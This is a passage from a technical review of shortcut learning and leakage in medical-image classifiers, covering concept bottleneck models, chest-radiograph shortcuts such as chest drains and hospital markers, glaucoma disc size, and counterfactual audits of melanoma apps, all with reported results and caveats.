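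Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to look for the image regions behind each bird concept. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg. This is weak evidence because saliency maps have general problems, and the researchers suspect that existing methods may be unsuited to bottleneck models. Still, a correct concept prediction does not establish that $g$ used the part of the image where a clinician would look for the concept.

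### Leakage

Shortcuts can also enter through the concept values. Most bottleneck models pass $f$ a probability or another continuous score instead of "present" or "absent". Leakage occurs when these scores carry information about the diagnosis that the true concept values do not.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes an animal classifier with two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts cannot distinguish them. Suppose $g$ gives cats 0.95 for fur and 0.90 for tail, and gives dogs the reverse. Both concept predictions are correct for every animal, yet $f$ can identify the species by checking which number is larger. Joint training favors this arrangement because it adds little concept error and greatly improves the final prediction.

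Margeloiu and colleagues found strong evidence of leakage in the knee data. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with an "oracle", a predictor that received the concept's true value. The table gives the error in the severity grade.

| Model | One concept (range across the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
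| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With a single concept, the joint model did nearly as well as with all ten, and far better than an oracle that predicted the grade from that concept's true value. The number labelled as one sign at one place in the knee therefore encoded much of the information about the overall grade, and a radiologist who read it as a measure of that sign would misunderstand the prediction. The sequential and independent models performed much closer to the oracle, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only reliable choice of the three.

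Leakage can occur even when $g$ is trained without the diagnosis. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained $g$ to recognise two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a four" and "is a five". They then trained $f$ to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. The images contained no fours or fives, so the true concept values were always "no", and accuracy should have been no better than 50%. The model reached 69%. The probability for "is a four" reflects how much a digit resembles a four even when it is not one, which helps to distinguish the other digits.

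The same could happen with a low score for a blue-white veil. If one clinic's lighting makes every lesion slightly bluer, the score could rise from 0.05 to 0.10 without any lesion having a veil. If that clinic also sees more melanomas, $f$ could learn to use the difference as a shortcut, even though it reflects the clinic's lighting and not the diagnostic criterion the score is named after.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues created data in which the label was positive if at least two of three independent concepts were present, then gave a model only two of the three. The true values of those two concepts support an AUROC of at most 0.875, because when one is present and the other absent, the third decides the label. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the missing concept, with an AUROC of about 0.75.

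### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to round each concept to "present" or "absent" before it reaches $f$. Researchers call such concepts hard, and continuous ones soft. Rounding removes the small differences in the cat and dog example, but it also discards legitimate uncertainty. Havasi and colleagues therefore built a hard model that predicts each concept using the ones already predicted, so it can learn, for instance, that fur and scales do not occur together.

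They tested it on the bird photographs and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital task was to predict a warning score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs.

| Model | Birds: all concepts correct / species correct | Hospital: all concepts correct / score correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 0.1% / 82.1% | 32.1% / 47.9% |
| Soft, independent | 48.1% / 72.8% | 38.7% / 45.9% |
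| Hard | 68.0% / 79.5% | 38.7% / 46.6% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in turn | 81.4% / 81.7% | 41.0% / 48.5% |

An image counts toward the 0.1% only if all 112 bird concepts are correct, so the figure can be this low even when most individual concepts are right. In the experiments by Koh and colleagues, a joint model with the same $\lambda$ got only about 3% of individual concepts wrong. A more informative result is that correcting concepts made the soft joint models less accurate, because it erased the leaked information on which $f$ relied, while the hard models improved. The new design took about seven times as long as a soft model for each pass through the hospital data.

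Even hard concepts can leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random boundaries, together captured a surprising amount about the digit images. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) proposes scoring each class by the concepts that belong to it instead of training $f$, so two classes with the same concepts receive the same score. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, keep soft concepts but obtain them with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. They report that these values contain no leaked information.

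Havasi and colleagues instead put the extra information in a side channel, a set of unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself. When they withheld some of the named concepts, the side channel raised the hard model's accuracy to that of the soft joint model, and corrections still worked. The model can also predict without the side channel, so an auditor can measure how much accuracy depends on information outside the named criteria. A large drop in accuracy without the side channel would call for further tests, because the channel could contain either a subtle sign of disease or the make of the camera.

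A low leakage score can also be misleading when a model doesn't use its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found almost no leakage in one of them, ECBM. That model predicts the label from the image, so its prediction doesn't rely on extra information in the concept values.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against eliminating all leakage. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, on this account, so a model without leakage will be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if the model remains accurate and corrections still help, and proposes encouraging this kind of leakage by penalising errors that remain after all the concepts have been corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate worry but treats them as a problem of neural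 networks in general. The main difficulty for an audit therefore remains, because a shortcut can make a model more accurate on familiar data without being visible in its concepts.

Clinicians are also unlikely to correct every concept. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when only some are corrected. In the earlier example of a severity score, suppose the true values are 1 for spurs and 1 for narrowing, but the model predicts 2 and 0. The total of 2 is right because the errors cancel. Correcting only the spurs value lowers the total to 1, which is wrong.

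Verghese and colleagues prove that corrections can also do harm on average, and that this harm has no upper limit even when leakage comes arbitrarily close to meeting the proposed conditions for being benign. In their experiments, the harm was greater when the set of concepts was less complete. Training for good results after full correction did not reliably prevent harm from partial correction. They therefore added a penalty for any single correction that increases the error, which substantially reduced the harm without lowering accuracy. In the retinal bottleneck models described earlier, even correcting every lesion slightly lowered plain accuracy.

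### Melanomas and other lesions with identical criteria

A bottleneck has a more basic limit if the criteria do not determine the diagnosis. Derm7pt is a collection of 1,011 skin lesions, 252 of them melanomas, annotated for all seven criteria of the seven-point checklist. In *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026) grouped the lesions by their annotations. Most criteria have several possible values, such as "absent", "typical" and "atypical" for the pigment network. The lesions had 305 distinct combinations of values, 50 of which included both melanomas and other lesions. Those 50 covered 306 images, or 30.3% of the collection, including 136 of the 252 melanomas.

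In one combination, four lesions all have irregular streaks, irregular dots or globules, and a blue-white veil, but only two are melanomas. A classifier that receives only these annotations must give all four the same answer, so it will get two wrong. Its best strategy is to choose the more common diagnosis for each combination, which gives 226 correct answers across the 50 conflicting combinations. Adding the 705 images without conflicts gives 931 out of 1,011, a maximum accuracy of 92.1%, compared with 75.1% for calling every lesion "not melanoma".

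The cap limits accuracy, but a classifier could still catch all 252 melanomas by flagging every conflicting combination, which would also raise 170 false alarms among the other 759 lesions. The cap is optimistic because it assumes the best answer for each combination is already known. Each combination has only about three images on average, so many may lack a conflict only because they are rare, and a larger collection would probably reveal more conflicts.

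*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy above the best that the true concepts allow. By that definition, a score above 92.1% on Derm7pt would be a sign of leakage. Nápoles and colleagues treat it as proof, but they calculated this cap for the whole collection and acknowledge that a test set with fewer conflicting images has a higher cap. Their proof also assumes that a classifier treats images with identical annotations identically. In a bottleneck model, $f$ receives predicted criteria, which can differ from the annotations. If $g$ predicts irregular streaks in only one of two identically annotated lesions, $f$ can classify them differently, even with hard concepts. The cap holds strictly only when $f$ receives the annotated values, for example after someone has replaced every prediction with the annotation. A score below the cap does not rule out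 leakage.

Where $g$ differs from the annotations, it could even be an improvement, because some annotations look wrong. Nápoles and colleagues show a melanoma and a seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless, waxy growth) that were both annotated only with hairpin-shaped blood vessels. In the photographs, the melanoma appears to have irregular pigment and irregular vessels, while the keratosis has regular pigment and true hairpin vessels, so corrected annotations would separate the two. This is the researchers' own reading, and they say dermatologists would need to confirm it.

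Other conflicts probably reflect real overlap between diseases. Irregular dots or globules appear in 79% of the conflicting images and 29% of the rest. Only 73% of lesions that have them along with a blue-white veil are melanomas. Some of these signs also appear in pigmented Spitz naevi, a kind of mole that can closely resemble melanoma. The checklist was not designed to settle every case, since even a high total is only grounds for suspicion.

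Nápoles and colleagues argue that genuine uncertainty is an important cause of these conflicts. For each conflicting combination, they calculated the share of images with the less common diagnosis. The average was 0.31, and they attribute only values below 0.2 to annotation errors. But this threshold is unreliable for combinations with few images, because one wrong annotation in a combination with two images can produce a share of 0.5. Four of the five most ambiguous combinations they list have only two images. The doubtful melanoma and keratosis pair also has a share of 0.5.

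The data therefore support both explanations but do not show how much each contributes. Several dermatologists could annotate the 306 images again without knowing the diagnoses. Conflicts that disappeared would point to poor labels, while those that remained would suggest that the criteria are insufficient or too coarsely recorded. Disagreement among the dermatologists would make the result harder to interpret. Adding criteria might also separate some of the lesions, but it would require annotating the whole collection for them.

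Nápoles and colleagues removed the conflicting images instead. They trained 19 networks with hard concepts on the remaining 705 images, which they cropped by hand to remove artefacts at the borders. The best network diagnosed 90% of the filtered test images correctly, but labelling every image "not melanoma" would be correct for 83.5% of the filtered collection. The filtering also removed more than half of the melanomas, including many of the hardest to distinguish, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of performance in a clinic.

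The same network predicted only 70% of the criteria correctly. Some of its mistakes may not have affected the diagnosis. But the researchers trained $f$ on the predictions of $g$, so $f$ could also have learned from the pattern of mistakes. For example, if $g$ wrongly predicted irregular streaks more often in melanomas than in moles, those errors would help $f$ reach the right diagnosis.

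## Chest radiographs: signs of disease or traces of treatment

Doctors usually treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube inserted through the chest wall to let out the air around the lung. The drain shows clearly on a radiograph, often more clearly than the thin line at the lung's edge that indicates the disease. If most training images labelled "pneumothorax" contain a drain, a model can score well by detecting the treatment. Unlike ink on the skin, which means only that a doctor was suspicious, a drain means that a doctor has already made the diagnosis.

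### Pneumothorax with and without a drain

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 radiographs labelled for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no chest drain. The first author, a radiologist, then labelled the test images for drains so the researchers could compare cases with and without them.

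| Pneumothorax cases | AUROC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% | – |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% | 60% |

Positive predictive value is the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct. At a cut-off where the model correctly cleared half of the images without a pneumothorax, it missed 1% of the treated cases and 15% of the untreated ones.

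Untreated patients matter most because they are the ones a correct prediction can help. According to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, an untreated pneumothorax is life-threatening, while a patient with a drain is at almost no further risk from it. But 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUROC mostly measured performance on patients whose doctors already knew the diagnosis. In an emergency department, where few patients would arrive with a drain, the AUROC of 0.77 for cases without drains would be a better guide to the model's performance than the overall 0.87.

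The gap cannot be attributed to the drain alone, because small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle enough that radiologists commonly miss them, and a model that ignored drains might also do worse on these patients. The researchers acknowledge that this could exaggerate the gap. They did not test the model on images with the drain removed and the collapsed lung unchanged, which would have separated the two explanations. The AUROCs are also hard to reconcile. If the researchers had compared both groups with the same images of patients without a pneumothorax, the overall figure would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91, but they report 0.87.

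Not every pneumothorax model has this weakness. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial model that can report up to 124 findings and compared its performance across subgroups, including patients with a drain. Its AUROC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax (without a dangerous build-up of pressure). Performance in every subgroup was statistically non-inferior to the overall result, and the researchers treated a difference of more than 0.05 as clinically significant.

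### Pneumonia and the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) showed that a model could gain accuracy by recognising where a radiograph came from. The study used 158,323 radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

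A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana. But its AUROC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The 0.931 was therefore misleading, because the model ranked patients within either of its training hospitals no better than it ranked patients in Indiana.

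Pooling the hospitals raised the AUROC because it added easy comparisons. At these rates of pneumonia, nearly three-quarters of the pairs in the combined test set consist of a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. A score based only on the hospital ranks all of those pairs correctly and ties on most of the others. Zech and colleagues calculated that such a score has an AUROC of 0.861.

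A model has to recognise the hospital to use this shortcut, and that turned out to be easy. A network trained to do so correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But when the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the corners would not have solved the problem.

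Zech and colleagues then varied the rate of pneumonia at each hospital to see whether models would exploit the difference. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate: Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
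| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the models did on images from the same two hospitals, but they did no better on images from Indiana. This is much stronger evidence than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, because the researchers deliberately changed the link between hospital and disease. It is less certain whether the imbalance also made the models worse in Indiana, because the Indiana collection has only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence interval around each figure in the last column extends roughly 0.08 to 0.10 either way.

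Training a model for a single hospital might not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable radiographs taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). Zech and colleagues also warned that a shortcut based on common medical practice could work in many hospitals and still be clinically useless. Their example was a model that misses pneumothorax in emergency patients because they have no chest tube.

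### COVID-19 and the edges of the image

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained models on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this setup using 408 positive images from a collection drawn from scientific publications and websites, and negative images from ChestX-ray14.

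The resulting models performed well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on the Valencia images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative cases came from the same region. Those models also performed well on images from their own source and poorly on images from others. The gap remained when they used simpler networks, and when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19 in it.

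Saliency maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but they also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, the image borders, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. A second network generated counterfactual images, making negative images resemble positive ones and vice versa. It altered the density of the lungs, as real disease would, but it also added or removed text markers and changed the borders.

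DeGrave and colleagues then edited the radiographs to test the features these results suggested. Swapping the text markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the predictions toward the class of the image each marker came from. This effect was significantly larger than the effect of swapping random patches of the same size, so editing alone cannot explain it. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. The height of the shoulders in the frame depends on how a technician positions the patient, and it differed between the data sources.

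DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared on outside data, and they argue that some of the remainder also came from shortcuts. Networks could detect a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays passed from front to back or back to front, in both collections. If either is related to COVID-19 in both collections, a model can use it as a shortcut and still pass an external test. The researchers measured the loss on outside data, but their argument about the remainder is weaker because they showed only that such shortcuts were available and did not measure how much the models used them.

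Later work suggests that much of the problem came from how researchers assembled the images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test a collection for one kind of difference between positive and negative images. The networks detected shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection compiled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. A clean result does not rule out shortcuts that the networks were not built to detect, such as patient position.

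### Hiding the lungs

An auditor who does not know which shortcut to look for can hide the part of the image that contains the disease and see whether the model still works. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, did this with 93,203 radiographs from PadChest, one of the two Valencia collections. They trained models to detect five conditions: an enlarged heart, pneumonia, partial lung collapse, pneumothorax and fluid around the lungs. Separate models learned from five versions of the images:

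- the full image
- the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the image with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the rectangle around the lungs

Models trained and tested on images with the whole rectangle containing the lungs hidden still reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A formula that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-rays reached 0.72 and 0.60 respectively, so the models were using more information from the remaining pixels than these three facts.

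This result shows that the images contain shortcuts, but not that a model trained on full images uses them, since such a model can also use the lungs. Sourget and colleagues therefore took the models trained on full images and tested them on images with parts hidden. For all five conditions, these models did better with only the surroundings visible than with only the lungs visible. With the lungs cut out along their outline, the scores for three of the conditions were close to chance or below it.

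Part of this has two innocent explanations. A radiograph reduced to two lung shapes on a black background looks nothing like the training images, and that alone could disrupt a model. The area outside the lungs also contains some real evidence of disease. The heart lies between the lungs, so it remains visible when only the lungs are hidden, and some fluid can collect outside the lung outline. Performance rose considerably when the models were given the whole rectangle, which includes this area.

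To check how much evidence remained, the researchers showed 75 images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The images with the region hidden contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart. This result supports the view that the models were using something a doctor would not count as evidence, but it comes from one reader, who also found full images difficult to read without knowing the direction of the X-rays.

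The models trained on full images also did badly on ChestX-ray14, with AUROCs from 0.56 for pneumothorax to 0.72 for an enlarged heart and for fluid. Models trained only on the lungs did no better on most conditions, so masking the surroundings during training did not produce a model that generalized. Masking would not have removed shortcuts inside the lungs, such as a drain.

### The right region and the wrong sign

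Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for signs of it in photographs of the retina, at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The disc has a pale hollow called the cup. A cup that is large relative to the disc suggests glaucoma, but the size of the disc itself does not. The researchers used Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 photographs from three cameras, with experts' outlines of the disc and cup.

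| Images used for training and testing | AUROC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.68 |
| Disc only, cut out along its outline | 0.78 |
| Disc only, in a rectangle | 0.64 |
| Disc hidden along its outline | 0.58 |
| Disc hidden by a rectangle | 0.44 |

Here the models failed when the researchers hid the disc and did best on images that showed only the disc, as one would expect of models that use the medical evidence. An auditor who looked only at this table would have found little sign of a shortcut.

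But the models could have been using the size of the disc instead of the proportion filled by the cup. To test this, Sourget and colleagues enlarged the cut-out slightly around the discs of patients with glaucoma and left the healthy discs unchanged. The AUROC of the model trained on discs alone rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. The enlargement did not change the ratio of cup to disc in any eye, so the model was responding strongly to the size of the visible area.

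The experiment is weaker evidence about models trained on full photographs, which do not have a black edge tracing the disc. That edge makes size unusually easy to measure, and the enlarged cut-outs also showed a little of the surrounding retina. Still, disc size is a plausible shortcut for models trained on full photographs. Clinicians make a similar mistake, tending to call large discs glaucomatous and small ones healthy. Since disc size varies between populations, a model that uses this shortcut could be less accurate for patients from groups that are rare in its training data.

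Hiding the disc removes its size, colour and cup together, so the resulting drop in performance cannot be attributed to any one of them. Saliency maps could not identify the feature that mattered either. They highlighted both the disc and the edge of the photograph, where the three cameras leave different traces.

The distinction between region and sign matters for methods that try to fix a model by directing it to the right region. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier so that its heat maps resemble an outline of the lungs, and measures how much of each map falls outside that outline. This could discourage a model from using text markers and borders, but would do little to stop it from using a chest drain, which often crosses the lung. A pneumothorax model that relied entirely on drains could still have heat maps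 well inside the outline.

### Shortcuts identified by a language model

Finding the drain shortcut required a radiologist to notice a pattern in the errors and then label the images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried a less laborious method, grouping the pneumothorax images into clusters with similar activations and comparing a cluster where the model made many errors with one where it made few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person reviewing the clusters could plausibly have spotted the difference. On a collection of bone radiographs, however, the same method barely separated the groups that a radiologist had already identified.

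Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a language model to spot shortcuts. They first split the activations of RAD-DINO, a general-purpose radiograph network, with a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, almost all zero for any given input, from which it can reconstruct the original activations. Each position in the list is a feature, and ideally it responds to one recognisable thing, such as a tube or a letter.

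The autoencoder produced 12,288 features. Fel and colleagues kept the 120 that best separated images with and without a pneumothorax, and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe each one and score it from 0 to 10. In one version, Claude scored how clearly the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. In the other, it scored only whether the feature marked something other than evidence of pneumothorax. Claude had no drain labels in either version. It gave 24 features a score of at least 8 in the first version and 38 in the second. Those 38 included features for drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders.

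The researchers used these features to rank 600 radiographs by how strongly they showed the suspected shortcut. They took the average difference in activations between high-ranked and low-ranked images as a direction, much like a CAV, and added further directions to capture variation, such as drains on different sides of the chest. They then trained a linear classifier on RAD-DINO's activations, with a penalty for relying on those directions. In the simplest version, the penalty is the square of the derivative whose sign TCAV counts.

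In the training set, 576 patients had both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 had neither, so a classifier could tell the two groups apart by the drain alone. The test set had 25 patients in each of the four combinations, and the main measure was accuracy in the worst-performing group. This was 33.3% without the penalty, and 56.0% for the same kind of classifier trained on data in which drains were equally common with and without a pneumothorax. With the penalty and several directions from the language model's features, worst-group accuracy matched or exceeded 56.0% in several cases, for both sets of features.

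The comparison between 33.3% and 56.0% fills a gap in the earlier evidence on drains because the test patients were the same and only the training data differed. The link between drains and labels in the training data must therefore have caused much of the failure. The penalty's success is harder to interpret. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in every group, so even the balanced classifier did poorly on its worst group. With 25 patients per group, one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, so a small advantage over the balanced classifier could come from one or two patients.

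The method also depended on drain labels more than the language model's role suggests. Fel and colleagues used labels from an automated drain detector to choose the 600 radiographs, so that drains were equally common with and without a pneumothorax. They also used the labels to choose the penalty strength and the number of directions, by checking accuracy in each group on separate patients. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain, so ranking those patients could not have separated those with a drain from those without.

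When a radiologist defines a concept, an auditor can check the definition against images. Two radiologists can label the same drains, and a third can find the images where they disagree. An autoencoder feature is defined only by the images that activate it, and its name is a guess about what those images share. The language model described one feature as the "oblique linear track of a chest drain" crossing the right side of the chest. The sign of a pneumothorax is also a thin line. If a feature responded to both, penalizing it would train the classifier to ignore some signs of the disease, and an auditor could not tell this from the feature's name.

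In this experiment, the directions built from the language model's features could be checked against one built from drain labels, and they captured nearly all of it. Fel and colleagues had no labels for the borders, leads and printed text in the second set, so the same check was not possible there. A radiologist could look through the 38 features in an afternoon and reject any that contained real evidence. That would be far less work than labelling thousands of images, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a sign of disease.

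## Five melanoma classifiers examined by dermatologists

In the pneumothorax experiment by Fel and colleagues, a language model described the features a network had learned. An earlier audit of skin classifiers relied on dermatologists instead. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues altered pictures of skin lesions until a classifier changed its prediction. Two dermatologists then described the differences in their own words. DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), gives a full account of the methods and results.

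The features they found fall into three groups. Endorsed features are those dermatologists use to recognise melanoma, such as an atypical pigment network. Debatable features, such as brown spots on the surrounding skin, may be related to a patient's risk but are not in any established guideline for diagnosing melanoma. Undesirable features, such as a pink tint, come from the way someone took or processed the picture.

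### The classifiers and the images

The researchers wanted a mix of academic and commercial classifiers, but they needed the complete networks, and the developers of several prominent systems declined to share theirs. They settled on five:

- DeepDerm reproduces an academic classifier acclaimed for matching dermatologists, with the same design and training images. It separates malignant from benign lesions in general, while the other four predict melanoma specifically.
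- ModelDerm 2018 is an academic classifier trained only on clinical photographs, meaning those taken with an ordinary camera. A later version has approval for public use in Europe.
- Scanoma is a commercial phone app for consumers.
- Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) is another consumer phone app.
- SIIM-ISIC is a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma competition, trained only on dermoscopic images. The original runs 90 networks on eight flipped or rotated copies of each picture, or 720 evaluations per prediction. The researchers trained three networks instead, which lowered the AUROC from 0.985 to 0.966.

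The researchers extracted the two apps' networks from the Android installation files. On 1,000 test images, their version of Scanoma gave nearly the same scores as the original, with a correlation of 0.99. Their copy of SSCD's network matched the original exactly, but they replaced the step in which the user draws a box around the lesion. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.92 with scores from a simulation of that step. The audit therefore describes the networks inside the apps, and the predictions could change depending on how a user frames the lesion.

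All the images showed either melanomas or harmless lesions that resemble them, such as moles and seborrhoeic keratoses.

| Collection | Images | Type | Use in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | 20,260 | Dermoscopic | Counterfactual images |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 889 | Clinical | Counterfactual images |
| DDI | 282 | Clinical | Accuracy only |

The ISIC diagnoses are more reliable than those in Fitzpatrick17k, with laboratory confirmation for 13,072 lesions, but most ISIC images show light skin, while Fitzpatrick17k has a wider range of skin tones. DDI was too small to train an image generator, but it is the only one of the three datasets known not to overlap with any classifier's training data.

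None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on DDI. That could be because the collection includes more images of dark skin and rare conditions, or because doctors tend to biopsy the lesions that are hardest to judge. SIIM-ISIC did better than the others on clinical photographs, although it had never trained on one. The classifiers' ranking changed from collection to collection, which suggested to the researchers that the classifiers relied on different features.

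### Generating the counterfactual images

The researchers first tried three kinds of saliency map. They learned only that a classifier might be focusing on the lesion, and even that depended on the kind of map. They decided against TCAV because of doubts about its validity, including its assumption that a single direction in the activations represents each concept well.

They chose counterfactual images, using a modified version of a technique called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. A generator network receives a picture and a target from 0 to 9. Target 0 asks for an altered copy that the classifier will score at 0.05 (very likely benign), and target 9 asks for one it will score at 0.95 (very likely malignant). The classifier itself stays fixed while the generator learns to minimise

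$$L_G = \lambda_{\text{GAN}} L_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}} L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_f L_f$$

Each term enforces a different requirement:

- $L_f$ is large when the classifier's score for the copy is far from the target.
- $L_{\text{GAN}}$ is large when a second network, the discriminator, can tell the copy from a real picture.
- $L_{\text{rec}}$ is large when the generator changes more than it needs to. It measures how well the generator reproduces a picture when asked to keep its score, and how well it can undo its own changes.

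The weights $\lambda$ balance these aims. The original technique gave $L_{\text{rec}}$ a weight of 100. The researchers gradually lowered it to 3, until they could see the differences between the benign and malignant copies. This choice, made by eye, affects how many differences a reader can find.

They also changed the discriminator, which in the original technique compares each copy with real pictures that receive the same prediction. If most melanomas in a collection had ink beside them, a convincing "malignant" copy would need ink too, even if the classifier ignored it. An auditor would then wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on ink. In the new version, the discriminator checks only whether a copy looks like a real picture, regardless of the prediction.

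To test this change, the researchers trained a separate classifier on images without any added marks, so it would not have learned to use a red dot in the corner. They then added a red dot to every melanoma in the generator's training images. The original technique altered the dot when it made counterfactuals, but the new version did not. This is good evidence that the change solved the problem for a small, separate mark, but weaker evidence for features that are hard to draw separately, such as a lesion's darkness and number of colours.

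The researchers trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and image type. Training each generator took between a week and a month on one graphics card.

For every picture, the generator made a benign copy and a malignant copy, and the dermatologists compared the two copies with each other. This protects against being misled by changes the generator makes to every image. If it slightly smoothed the skin each time, for example, comparing the original with the malignant copy would wrongly suggest that smooth skin raises the score. The two copies would be equally smooth, so comparing them would not show this difference.

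### Blinded descriptions in free text

The researchers kept a pair only if the classifier scored the two copies on opposite sides of its cut-off and neither dermatologist saw obvious flaws in them. To make the classifiers comparable, they used a picture only if its copies met both criteria for all five. This left 92 clinical photographs, and they included 100 dermoscopic images to match, giving 960 pairs. The readers later excluded another 4% of the images because flaws made them impossible to assess.

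Each dermatologist first chose the copy that looked more like melanoma, then listed every feature they thought differed between the copies and which copy showed more of it. They did not know which copy was meant to be malignant or which classifier it came from. Without this blinding, they might have looked harder for signs of melanoma in the malignant copy. Both dermatologists, Zhuo Ran Cai and Roxana Daneshjou, also co-wrote the study, so they knew its aims.

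For the first 100 pairs, the readers wrote their observations in free text, such as "skin lines more prominent". The researchers then grouped these phrases into a menu that made the remaining pairs faster to assess, but the readers could still type anything not on it. Free text let them report a pink tint and the texture of the surrounding skin, which a checklist of melanoma criteria, such as an atypical pigment network, would have left out. At about half an hour for 20 pairs, the whole set would take each reader around 24 hours.

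The researchers then calculated how often the readers noted each feature and which copy showed more of it. They called a feature predominantly malignant if the readers found more of it in the malignant copy at least twice as often as in the benign one. Suppose a reader notes a difference in hair in 40 of 100 pairs. If the malignant copy has more hair in 30 pairs and the benign copy in 10, hair counts as predominantly malignant, with a frequency of 30%. If the split is 25 to 15, hair has no predominant direction.

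### Endorsed, debatable and undesirable features

| Feature | Group | Copies that showed more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Darker pigment in the lesion | Endorsed | Malignant for all five classifiers, except ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Endorsed | Usually malignant |
| Atypical pigment network | Endorsed | Malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Debatable | Malignant or benign, depending on the classifier |
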